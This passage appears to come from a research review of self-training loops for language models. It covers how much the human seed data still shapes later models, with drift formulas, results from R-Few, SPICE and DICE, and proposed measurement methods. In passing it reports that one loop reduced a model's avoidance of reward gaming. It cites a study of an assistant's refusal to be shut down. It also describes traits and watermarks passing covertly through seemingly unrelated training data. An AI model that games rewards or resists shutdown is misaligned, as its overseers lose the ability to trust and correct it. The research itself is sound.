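Developers can limit this kind of drift by putting human data back into every round. A simple model shows how much to expect. Suppose the first model matches its seed, and the text any model writes for the next round lies a distance $\delta$ further from the seed than the model itself. If a share $\alpha$ of each round's training data comes from the seed, and the next model matches the average of its data, then

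$$
d_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)(d_t+\delta), \qquad d_\infty = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\delta}{\alpha}
$$

where $d_t$ is the distance from the seed after $t$ rounds and $d_\infty$ is the level at which it settles. With 5% human data the distance settles at 19$\delta$, and with 20% at 4$\delta$. With none, it grows by $\delta$ every round without limit. If the terse volunteer's answers average 300 characters and each round adds 60, answers would settle at 1,440 characters with 5% human data and at 540 with 20%.

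Settling takes time, though. The table gives the distance in multiples of $\delta$.

| Human data in each round | After 4 rounds | After 15 rounds | After 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 15 | 50 | None |
| 1% | 3.9 | 13.9 | 39.1 | 99 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 10.2 | 17.5 | 19 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| All old data kept | 1.3 | 2.4 | 3.5 | None |

In the last row, each round adds as many generated examples as the seed contained, discards nothing and trains a fresh model on the whole collection. The human share falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on, but the newest text is also a shrinking share of the data, so round $t$ adds only $\delta/(t+1)$. Having 5% human data would make little difference over the three or four rounds of a typical loop.

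The model assumes that drift has the same size and direction in every round. If the direction were random, the drifts would partly cancel, and the typical distance with 5% human data would settle near 3$\delta$ instead of 19$\delta$. The model also assumes that a human example has as much influence as a generated one and that each new model fully learns its mixture. DPO breaks the assumption of equal influence because it can exaggerate a small difference, and a short training run leaves the mixture only partly learned.

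The seed's influence depends instead on the gap between loops with different seeds, which constant drift leaves unchanged. If a judge moves answers a fraction $k$ of the way towards one favoured length in each round, the gap shrinks by that fraction every round without human data. With human data, it settles at

$$
\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+k-\alpha k}
$$

of the original gap. If $k$ is 20%, then 5% human data preserves 21% of the gap permanently and 20% preserves 56%. A small share that does little in the first few rounds can therefore stop the seed's influence from vanishing.

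Most formal work on mixing real and synthetic data concerns accuracy. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) proves, for a simplified version of next-token prediction, that performance can't improve without a continual supply of real data. Reusing the seed data adds no new information because the first model has already seen it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends mixing real data into every round, but notes that the safe share of synthetic data depends on the task, so there is no reason to expect 5% real data to be enough for every task.

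### R-Few and its human examples

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* describes R-Few, which adds human anchor data to R-Zero. The anchor data are a random 1% or 5% (about 2,300 or 11,600 items) of WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 questions and answers mined from the web.

R-Few uses human examples in two places. Each time the Challenger writes a question, its prompt contains zero to five human examples, chosen at random. The Solver then trains on human and generated questions together. It attempts each question eight times, and the loop keeps those of medium difficulty, with a success rate between 30% and 70%. Human questions carry extra weight in the reward because generated ones far outnumber them. The Challenger trains for five steps and the Solver for ten, and the cycle repeats ten times.

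The table shows average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. General-Reasoner is a model trained on all of WebInstruct.

| Model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With the larger model, R-Few slightly outscored General-Reasoner while using a twentieth as much human data. With the smaller model, it closed about 40% of the gap between R-Zero and General-Reasoner.

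The 1% and 5% figures are shares of WebInstruct, not of each round's training data, so they can't be used in the drift formula. The human share of the training data probably changes from round to round, because the difficulty filter drops a human question once the Solver answers it correctly more than 70% of the time.

R-Few differs from R-Zero in more than its use of human examples. It also gives the Challenger a short supervised warm-up, filters questions during training, and prompts for problems from any school or university subject, whereas R-Zero's published prompt is for mathematics problems. Removing either the filter or the warm-up lowered R-Few's average on the five mathematics tests from 71.0 to 69.1, a drop of more than half its 3.4-point lead over R-Zero. The paper has no run that removes only the human examples, so their own contribution is unknown.

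It is also unclear whether the Challenger's reward included similarity to the human examples. The text describes a term that measures this similarity by comparing the embeddings of the generated question and the examples, but neither the printed formula nor the printed algorithm includes it. If the experiments used the term, the loop rewarded the Challenger for staying near the anchor data. Otherwise, only the examples in the prompt kept it near that data.

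Keeping human data in the loop most clearly affected the Challenger's questions. In R-Zero, the variety of two-word sequences in these questions fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. The apparent recovery that followed came only from the questions becoming far longer. In R-Few, variety and length both stayed stable. Questions grew harder in both loops, as measured by how often the pretrained Qwen3-8B got them wrong, but in R-Zero much of the added difficulty came from length.

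R-Few also levelled off later than R-Zero, but the size of that advantage is hard to judge because R-Zero peaked in very different rounds in different studies.

### Human data from a single subject

The R-Few experiments come close to swapping seeds. WebInstruct labels its questions by subject, so the researchers could run the loop with human data from one subject at a time, then test each model on the subject categories of MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test. Data from a subject tended to help most in that subject. Mathematics data helped the widest range of subjects, and the links between mathematics and physics and between business and economics were strong.

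This is good evidence that the content of the human data shapes the result, not just its presence. But the human data is added again in every round, so the test doesn't show how long a subject would keep its advantage if the data were removed after round one. It also doesn't separate the effects of the two uses of the data, since a Solver that trains directly on physics questions should get better at physics even if the Challenger ignores the examples it is given.

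### Replaying old preference pairs

DICE reuses old preferences rather than old questions. In each round, Chen and colleagues mixed newly generated preference pairs with about 10,000 of the UltraFeedback pairs that had trained their starting models. They wanted to keep the model from relying entirely on its own imperfect scores and from forgetting what it had learned. They describe the old pairs as human preference data, although GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's ratings.

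The table gives the better length-controlled win rate from two rounds on AlpacaEval 2 for each mixture.

| Share of old pairs | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.9% | 26.9% |
| 10% | Not tried | 27.6% |
| 25% | 17.9% | 24.8% |
| 50% | 20.7% | 23.6% |
| 75% | 16.9% | 22.6% |
| 100% | 13.4% | 22.5% |

The best mixture beat no replay by 1.8 points for Zephyr and 0.6 for Llama 3. On Arena-Hard, Zephyr gained 0.8 points and Llama 3 gained nothing, well within the margin of error. Zephyr's dip at 25% suggests that differences of a point or two are partly noise. The harm from too much replay is much clearer. Chen and colleagues think Llama 3 needed less replay because its own responses were better.

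Their analysis explains why old pairs aren't enough on their own. DPO directly lowers the probability of the losing responses in its training pairs. Suppose a model has recently started ending every answer about hinges with a warning to consult a professional. If no pair in the old dataset contains that habit, replaying the dataset does not directly make it less likely. Newly sampled responses do contain it, so a good judge can mark it down.

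The drift formula would have ranked 100% replay best, since it keeps the model closest to its starting data, but staying closest to that data doesn't necessarily produce the best answers.

### Documents in place of examples

In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) based a training loop on 20,000 web documents and used no ready-made questions or answers. One model plays two roles. As the Challenger, it reads a document, writes a question and takes the correct answer from the text. As the Reasoner, it answers the question without seeing the document.

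The Challenger earns most for questions that the Reasoner gets right half the time. For a valid question, the reward is

$$
\exp\left(-\frac{(v-0.25)^2}{0.02}\right), \qquad v = p(1-p)
$$

where $p$ is the share of the Reasoner's eight attempts that are correct. Four correct attempts earn a reward of 1, seven earn 0.37, and eight earn 0.04.

One document described the sizes of the Sun and Moon and their role in eclipses. At step 50 of training, the Challenger generated a question from it about the Moon's diameter. By step 480, it generated one from the same text about how far away a star must be for an alien moon to cover it exactly, which requires working with ratios. A model can therefore keep generating new questions from a fixed document as it improves.

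On the nine tests used for R-Few, SPICE averaged 51.4 with Qwen3-4B, and R-Few with 5% of WebInstruct averaged 50.7. With Qwen3-8B, SPICE averaged 55.4 and R-Few 56.7. Neither lead is reliable. The R-Few researchers copied the SPICE scores from Liu and colleagues instead of rerunning the method. Both teams ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B, and their averages on these tests differ by 1.6 points, more than twice SPICE's lead. R-Few's lead with Qwen3-8B comes mostly from one science test, GPQA-Diamond, where it answered about 14 more of the 198 questions correctly.

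So labelled examples aren't necessary for gains of this size. But SPICE doesn't show that a loop can work without human writing, because its web documents contain a great deal of it, probably far more than R-Few's anchor data does.

Liu and colleagues also tested what the documents contribute. In a direct comparison on Qwen3-4B, the loop reached 43.9 on their wider set of 11 tests with documents and 40.7 without. They then changed the collection:

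| Documents | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning only | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Mathematics only | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

Changing the collection moved the mathematics average by 9 points and the general average by 7. This agrees with R-Few's single-subject test and is stronger evidence that human material influences the questions, because the Reasoner never trains on the documents directly. As in R-Few, every round uses the human material again.

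### Does the outside help have to be human?

Documents give SPICE varied subjects and answers that don't depend on the model's own vote, both of which R-Zero lacks. Liu and colleagues cite a drop in the accuracy of R-Zero's majority-vote labels from 79% to 63% as training continues. Either the variety or the independent answers might explain SPICE's gains, and other work suggests that both can help without human examples.

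*R-Diverse* uses no human examples and aims only to increase variety, by penalizing questions that repeat past ones. Its published tests use different scoring from R-Few's, so the fairest comparison is between each method's gains over its own run of R-Zero on the tests they share. With Qwen3-4B, *R-Diverse* gained 2.3 points in mathematics and 1.5 in general reasoning, nearly as much as the 2.7 and 1.7 points R-Few gained using human examples from 5% of WebInstruct.

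Replay can also help when the old data are machine-made. *R-Diverse* fills 30% of each round's Solver data with the loop's own earlier questions and answers, and leaving them out lowered mathematics scores by 1.4 points. Some of the benefit of replaying human data may therefore come from keeping old data of any kind.

A stronger outside model is less reliable. In one SPICE baseline, a fixed Qwen3-32B wrote the questions. With those questions, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.0 on Liu and colleagues' 11 tests, compared with 39.5 for R-Zero and 44.9 for SPICE. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 45.6, slightly below R-Zero's 46.3. As for correctness, true labels were enough to stop the loss of solvable problems in Song and colleagues' experiments.

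*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that, in general, a loop must keep adding information the model can learn from, some of it from outside the loop. On that view, human data are one source among several. But the evidence comes almost entirely from tests with correct answers. A memory of past questions can keep a loop from repeating itself, but it can't show that the volunteer preferred two sentences to a seven-step list.

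Behaviour that the reward doesn't measure may need separate protection. In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an outside language model supervise R-Zero and Absolute Zero. The outside model criticises the loop's tasks, reasoning and answers without supplying solutions, and a summary of its criticism goes into the prompt for the next step.

One test measured how often a model avoided gaming a reward. The pretrained Qwen3-8B did so in 61% of cases. The figure was 34% after R-Zero, 44% with a fixed set of written rules in the prompt, and 73% with the supervisor. Mathematics and coding scores changed by less than a point. The percentages fit a test of only about 41 cases, so each case is worth more than two points, but a fall of 27 points is too large to dismiss. R-Zero had weakened this behaviour while its benchmark scores rose, and a supervisor that used no human examples from the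 seed restored it. The supervisor was a trained assistant, so it may have brought in human preferences from its own training.

### How much human data, and at what cost

Models can learn a lot of mathematics from small amounts of labelled data. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes EasyRL, in which a model with a few labelled problems labels others itself and trains on them over several rounds. The table compares EasyRL with ordinary reinforcement learning on the labelled problems alone, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on five mathematics tests.

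| Share of problems with labels | Labelled problems alone | EasyRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34.3 | 38.2 |
| 5% | 34.9 | 39.7 |
| 10% | 35.7 | 40.3 |
| 30% | 37.1 | 40.7 |
| 100% | 39.5 | Not applicable |

Raising the share of labels from 1% to 10% added 2.1 points to EasyRL's score, and raising it from 10% to 30% added only 0.4. EasyRL's apparent win over full labelling is doubtful because it depends on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, on which EasyRL with 10% of the labels solved four and the fully labelled model solved one. Without that test, the fully labelled model is ahead by 48.6 to 47.1.

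Keeping human data can also prevent damage without making the generated data useful. Luo and colleagues kept the human examples in every round and added new generated ones, as in the last row of the drift table. After five rounds of adding SELF-INSTRUCT data, all five models scored above their starting point but 0.5 to 0.9 points below a model trained on the human examples alone. When the generated questions instead targeted each model's weaknesses, the models scored 0.7 to 1.0 points above the human-only model. In a nine-round run with that method, scores kept rising on every benchmark, though the gains shrank towards the end. The outside model that labelled the answers may also have helped.

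Keeping human data in the loop also limits useful change. The drift formula applies to any movement away from the seed, so a loop with 20% human data could never drift further than four rounds' worth of change, whether that change was padding or better advice. SPIN is the extreme case because its fixed target is the seed's answers.

Human questions seem to restrict a loop less than human answers do. Yu and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of question a set contains. Without a seed, questions from the two most varied models scored 11.1 and 12.0. The seed of 175 human-written SELF-INSTRUCT tasks scored 20.0, and a method that prompted with the dataset as a whole produced questions that scored 29.1. Methods that expanded on a few examples at a time scored closer to the seed. In a single pass, human examples widened the range of questions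 by an amount that depended on how the prompt used them.

R-Few lets the Challenger explore by sometimes showing it no examples. If the number of examples is equally likely to be anything from zero to five, one prompt in six has none. The published ablations don't vary this proportion, so nobody knows whether raising it would have led to better questions or a return to R-Zero's long ones.

Anchors also become less useful for training as the model improves. *D$^2$Evo* (2026) therefore chooses new ones each round from a pool of about 7,000 real problems, keeping those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current Solver. This keeps the human data useful, but it also means that which human examples stay in the loop depends on the model's progress. Simple questions drop out first, and in a loop that gave household advice, these might include the one about candle wax.

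## How the seed's remaining influence could be measured

Keeping human data in a training loop changes how the model behaves, but measuring how much the choice of that data still matters requires comparing runs that use different human data. Most studies instead report that gains level off, output narrows, answers grow longer and the style moves away from the seed's. All four can happen while the seed's influence is intact. For example, two models might both end with flat scores and long, uniform answers, yet one writes lists about oil and the other writes essays about carpenters because the volunteers who wrote their seed data did. Similarity to the seed is also unreliable evidence of its influence, since pretraining alone could have produced the similarity.

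A symptom can have a cause outside the data. *Break Step* traces one rapid loss of variety to the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, which is unrelated to the seed data. In the text-generation program vLLM, texts generated in a batch with a single random seed share the same random draws, so the same phrases are chosen by chance in many unrelated texts. Training makes those phrases more likely, and if the next round reuses the random seed, the same draws favour them again. When the random seed was reused, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds, but it ended at 0.95 when each round had a new random seed.

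### Swapping the seed

A seed-swap comparison runs the same loop several times from seed A and several times from seed B. The pretrained model and all other settings stay the same, but each run uses new random draws. After every round, the researchers give all the models the same test and measure how far apart they are, for example by the difference in how often they answer with a list. The measure is

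$$
G_t = D_t(A,B) - \frac{D_t(A,A)+D_t(B,B)}{2}, \qquad R_t = \frac{G_t}{G_1}
$$

Here $D_t(A,B)$ is the average distance after round $t$ between a model from seed A and one from seed B. $D_t(A,A)$ and $D_t(B,B)$ are the average distances between models from repeated runs of the same seed. $G_t$ is the distance between the two seeds' models after subtracting chance differences, and $R_t$ is $G_t$ as a share of its value after round one.

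In an invented example, models from different seeds are 0.40 apart on average after round one, and repeats of one seed are 0.10 apart, so $G_1$ is 0.30. After round three the distances are 0.25 and 0.10, so $G_3$ is 0.15 and $R_3$ is 0.5, meaning half of the seed's round-one influence remains after two more rounds. Without subtracting the distance between repeats, the result would have been about 63%.

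Repeating the training runs removes noise and also shows how much the resulting models vary. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that a dataset determines a distribution of possible models, because training is random, and that influence should mean a change in this distribution. In one of the paper's examples, removing a single data point changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs.

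A seed could have the same kind of effect. Suppose that loops from seed A always end up writing only true expressions, as in the True/False experiment, while loops from seed B are equally likely to end up writing only true or only false ones. One run from each seed would give matching models half the time. With many repeats, $D(A,B)$ is 0.5, the within-seed distances are 0 for A and 0.5 for B, and the gap is 0.25.

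The random draws must be independent. If every run from seed A used one random seed and every run from seed B used another, phrases that became common by chance would look like an effect of the human data. Giving each request its own random seed prevents this.

The result also depends on the choice of distance. Often the squared distance is the sum of the squared real difference and the squared chance difference. Removing chance differences on that assumption would leave 59% in the example instead of 50%. Researchers should therefore choose the calculation before they see the results. They should also measure the model trained only on the seed, because dividing by the round-one value hides any influence lost in that round.

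### When a half-life makes sense

A half-life is meaningful only if the gap shrinks by about the same fraction each round. If a fraction $r$ of the gap remains after each round, the half-life is $\ln 2/\ln(1/r)$ rounds. In the example, $r$ is 0.71 and the half-life is two rounds, so a quarter of the influence should remain after four rounds and an eighth after six.

Two measurements aren't enough to test that prediction, and small errors make the estimate very uncertain. If each of the four distances in the example has an error of 0.03, the remaining share is 50%, give or take 16 percentage points, and the half-life could easily be from 1.3 to 3.3 rounds.

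Some loops have no half-life. If the loop reuses its seed, the gap can settle above zero. If training rewards the model's most common answer, the gap can grow. In the earlier example with three possible answers, it grew from 9 points after round one to 92 after round five, so $R_5$ is about ten. The gap can also rise before it falls. If the two seeds produce nearly identical models at round one, $G_1$ is close to zero and the ratio means little, so researchers should report $G_t$ as well.

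### Cheaper tests on text

Several tests need only one loop and a copy of its seed.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of held-out seed demonstrations under later models | Whether seed-like answers are still probable | Whether the model would begin such an answer itself, since the test supplies the human's earlier words |
| A classifier trained to tell seed text from generated text | Any consistent difference, even one that no one thought to measure | Influence hidden behind a trivial difference, such as an added greeting |
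| Similarity of each generated text to its nearest seed example | Copying, paraphrase and shared subjects | Tone, layout and standards of judgement |
| A small model trained on the seed that scores each round's text | Drift in wording and phrasing | Drift towards bland text, which is easy to predict and can look more seed-like than the seed |

The last test adapts the learnable information gain of Wang and colleagues, who fitted their small model to the previous round's text. They had good reason to look for a new measure, because in their main 15-round run, reward variance, the model's entropy and two standard measures of variety all fluctuated without tracking the fall in accuracy.

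A score from one loop is hard to interpret. Suppose a later model's perplexity on volunteer A's held-out answers has risen from 8 to 12. The model could be forgetting A, or it could be getting worse at predicting human answers in general. If its perplexity on volunteer B's answers has also risen by half, from 10 to 15, the decline is general and the model hasn't lost its leaning towards A. The second seed serves as a control, as a matched model trained on real text did for Gupte and colleagues.

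The other tests also improve with a second seed. A small model can be trained on each seed, and the difference between the two models' scores for the same text shows which seed the text resembles more. Bland text scores higher under both models, so the effect of blandness on the difference mostly cancels out. A text's similarity to the nearest seed example should be compared with its similarity to the nearest example in an unused seed of the same size, because a larger seed offers more chances of a close match.

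Researchers can train a classifier to tell loop A's answers from loop B's. They must test it on runs left out of its training, because otherwise it may only recognise the quirks of particular runs. Accuracy above 50% then shows that the seed still influences the text, but accuracy of 50% might only mean that the classifier was too weak to detect the influence.

Such traces can survive at least one round of training on another model's text. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026), models trained on the output of one of three teachers reproduced that teacher's characteristic sentence patterns, even after the researchers removed formatting markers. Short lists of patterns worked best for identifying the teacher, because longer ones included patterns common to all the models.

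### Influence functions

Ancestry records can show which seed examples a task came from, but they may not show how much those examples affected the model. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) found that, in models for tabular data, an example's provenance and its effect on a retrained model are related but distinct.

Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. The usual formula is

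$$
I(z,q) = \nabla_\theta \ell(q)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z)
$$

where $z$ is a training example, $q$ is the response to be explained, $\ell$ is the loss and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The gradients give the direction in which each loss changes fastest. If learning $z$ also makes $q$ more probable, the two point in similar directions and the score is positive. $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, corrects for the fact that some weights can change freely while others can't.

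Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. One response they studied was an AI assistant's refusal to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts shared short phrases with the response, such as "continue existing". For the largest model, they shared its theme, and the most influential was a scene in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay. An influence function might therefore find a volunteer's effect that a search for similar wording would miss.

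However, Grosse and colleagues computed influence only for pretraining data, not for fine-tuning data. Their estimates also describe small changes around the finished weights rather than full retraining. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites further evidence that their estimates can correspond only weakly to the effects of real changes to the data.

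Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a more controlled test. They trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. They could then check that the models had learned it from those sentences, and see whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but didn't always contain the construction or fact.

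A self-training loop adds another difficulty. If the volunteer's candle-wax answer is removed, the first model changes, and so do the instructions it writes, the responses it gives and the pairs that train its successor. A standard influence function holds all that later data fixed. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, shows what this leaves out:

$$
I_{\text{full}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[I_{\text{fixed}}\bigr] + \sum_c \dot Q(c)\,F(c)
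$$

Here $c$ is one possible sequence of later training data, $\dot Q(c)$ is how quickly the probability of $c$ changes as the example gains weight, and $F(c)$ is how the final model behaves after training on $c$. The first term is the example's average effect with later data fixed, and the second is its effect through changes in the data generated.

Rege proves that calculations on fixed data can't recover the second term in general and can even get the sign wrong. This might happen with a bad seed answer. Suppose it teaches the first model to recommend sandpaper for a squeaky hinge, the judge marks those answers as losers, and the next model learns to avoid them. With the later pairs held fixed, removing the seed answer looks like an improvement. In a real rerun, removing it might also remove the pairs that taught the next model to avoid recommending sandpaper.

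When the learning rate is small enough, the error shrinks with the square of that rate. This probably doesn't ensure a small error in loops like Yuan and colleagues', where many small steps together made answers 42% longer in one round. Rege also describes a compromise in which later data respond to the change for a few rounds and then stay fixed.

### Planted markers

Researchers could follow particular examples more simply by planting something recognisable in the seed. Volunteer A might end some answers with "a drop is plenty", and researchers could count how often the phrase appears in each round and in loops whose seed lacked it.

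Less visible markers can survive too. Sander and colleagues (2024) gave a model's output a watermark, a slight statistical bias in its choice of words. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that a model trained on that output picked up the bias, too weakly for standard detectors but clearly enough for a purpose-built test. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025) describes deliberately mislabelled images whose wrong labels passed from one model to another through synthetic images that looked quite different.

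However, tracking a marker shows only how long that marker survives. A rare phrase may vanish in two rounds while the volunteer's brevity lasts for ten. Planting several markers at different frequencies would show how much the result depends on the choice of marker.

### Influence that the text doesn't show

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure, in which a teacher model is instructed to be obsessed with cats and then continues sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal.

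A simplified argument explains why sharing a base model helps. Suppose the teacher is the base model plus a small change in weights, $\Delta$, and the student starts from the same base. On any text, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by roughly $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to the weights. One gradient step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this move and the teacher's change is

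$$
\Delta^\top\bigl(\eta J^\top J\Delta\bigr) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0
$$

If the student and teacher share a base model, a small training step never moves the student against the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. Self-training loops meet this condition almost automatically, though the overlap between the two models' changes may be too small to affect behaviour.

Evidence of transfer between unrelated models is mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether three animal preferences transferred between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction, and found that none did. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer, but it was much weaker than between identical models. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of students named the animal with a higher probability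 than any control student did, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in initial weights and pretraining data order, 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

Tang and colleagues also found that the frequencies of the seemingly unrelated numbers could produce part of the transfer. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then trained students on sequences of random numbers drawn at those frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. They also produced the effect with full fine-tuning, so it doesn't always depend on LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

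The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% after training on data unrelated to counting.

Vo and colleagues followed a trait for ten rounds. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples that gave the owl as an answer, had it continue number sequences, and removed every completion that contained a word. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers and used that copy to generate the numbers for the next round. They ran three such chains and asked each model to choose an animal.

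| Measure | Model trained on owl examples | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention an owl | 100% | 56% | 21% |
| Internal shift towards the owl-trained models, as a share of the first model's | 100% | 71–80% | 56–58% |

The original model never mentioned an owl in 300 answers. The internal measure is based on the difference in average activity between the owl-trained models and the original. It fell by 4.5% per round over the first five rounds and by 1.5% per round after that. Those rates correspond to half-lives of 15 and 46 rounds, so no single half-life describes the decline.

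When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the standing instruction present during training, none of the 180 answers from the round-ten models mentioned an owl, but the internal shift was still there on every question. They then added a round-ten model's shift to the original model's activity, and 19% of the original model's answers mentioned owls without the system prompt. The same procedure with a control chain that never had the owl training produced no mentions of owls.

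A test of the text in one setting could therefore miss influence that remained. However, the evidence covers only one trait in one base model, and Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains because the first models in those chains produced unusually many usable number sequences. A seed-swap comparison should test models in several settings and, where possible, compare their internal activity.

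### Twenty rounds with planted traits

Of the experiments described here, the one by Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* comes closest to tracking a seed's influence over many rounds. They trained models on small sets of examples, each set expressing one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone. They then trained each new model on the previous model's answers to questions about personal dilemmas, and used GPT-4o mini to score how strongly the trait came through.

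When every round restarted from the original model and used enough examples, the mystical tone held steady for 20 rounds. With less data, the outcome was erratic. In one setup, superstitious optimism grew stronger with 24 seed examples but nearly disappeared by round six with 26.

DPO gave a different result when each round continued from the latest model. Traits often grew stronger, sometimes to an extreme, and restarting each round from the original model mostly prevented this. But the winning responses always came from the latest model and the losing ones from the original, so every round pushed the model further from the original. A loop with a judge doesn't necessarily do that.

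Roe and colleagues also took four fine-tuning runs in which a trait had grown and repeated each one ten times with new random seeds. When they kept the first model trained on the seed data, growth recurred in five of ten runs for flattery and in none for superstitious optimism. When they retrained that model too, the growth never recurred. Each repeat in a seed-swap comparison should therefore start by retraining on the seed data, or chance effects from one training run will be mistaken for the seed data's influence.

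Language models wrote the examples that the traits came from, with no human rankings, and the scores measured each trait separately rather than the distance between loops. Guo and colleagues used two starting texts, and Yuan and colleagues did a run without examples of judging. These are other parts of a seed-swap comparison, but neither study followed a human-written assistant seed for more than two rounds.

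### An experiment that would answer the question

A full experiment would vary the style, judging and content of the seed independently.

| Part of the seed | Version 1 | Version 2 | Comparison of later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Brief paragraphs | Long lists | Length, lists, greetings and first-person remarks in answers to held-out instructions |
| Judging | Raters prefer brevity | Raters prefer thoroughness | Share of a fixed set of response pairs that two models rank differently |
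| Content | Household questions | Travel questions | Subjects of 1,000 instructions that each model writes without examples |

Combining the versions in every way gives eight seeds. Three repeats of each make 24 loops, of which 12 have one version of any given part and 12 have the other. Each loop would run for at least eight rounds, with all three comparisons after every round, in three arms:

- **Inherited influence.** After training the first model, the researchers delete the seed. Each model writes its own instructions from generated examples and judges its own answers, and the previous model serves as the DPO reference.
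- **Re-supplied influence.** The loop is the same, except that seed examples appear in the prompts and make up a fixed share of each round's training data.
- **Fresh human data.** The same first models train for as many steps on new human-written and human-ranked data, identical for all eight seeds.

The third arm shows how quickly any further training would erase the seed's influence. If the gap closes just as fast in the inherited arm, self-generated data has no special effect. If it closes more slowly there, the model's own text is helping to preserve that influence.

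The design needs 576 rounds of training, which is a lot, but Vo and colleagues trained more than 30 generations of a 7-billion-parameter model on one rented graphics processor. A pilot with two seeds and four repeats would need 192 rounds, though it couldn't separate the effects of style, judging and content.

Even the full design would detect only large effects on close calls. Suppose nine of the 12 loops with the list-writing volunteers ended up favouring lists, compared with three of the 12 with the volunteers who wrote briefly. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. If the counts were eight and four instead, chance would produce a gap at least that large 22% of the time.

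Varying the parts of the seed separately would also show when one part changes behavior that came from another. For example, the raters' preference for thoroughness might barely affect the first model's answers but make later answers much longer by round eight, because the judge chooses the winners. By then, the raters could have more influence on the model's style than the people who wrote the seed answers.
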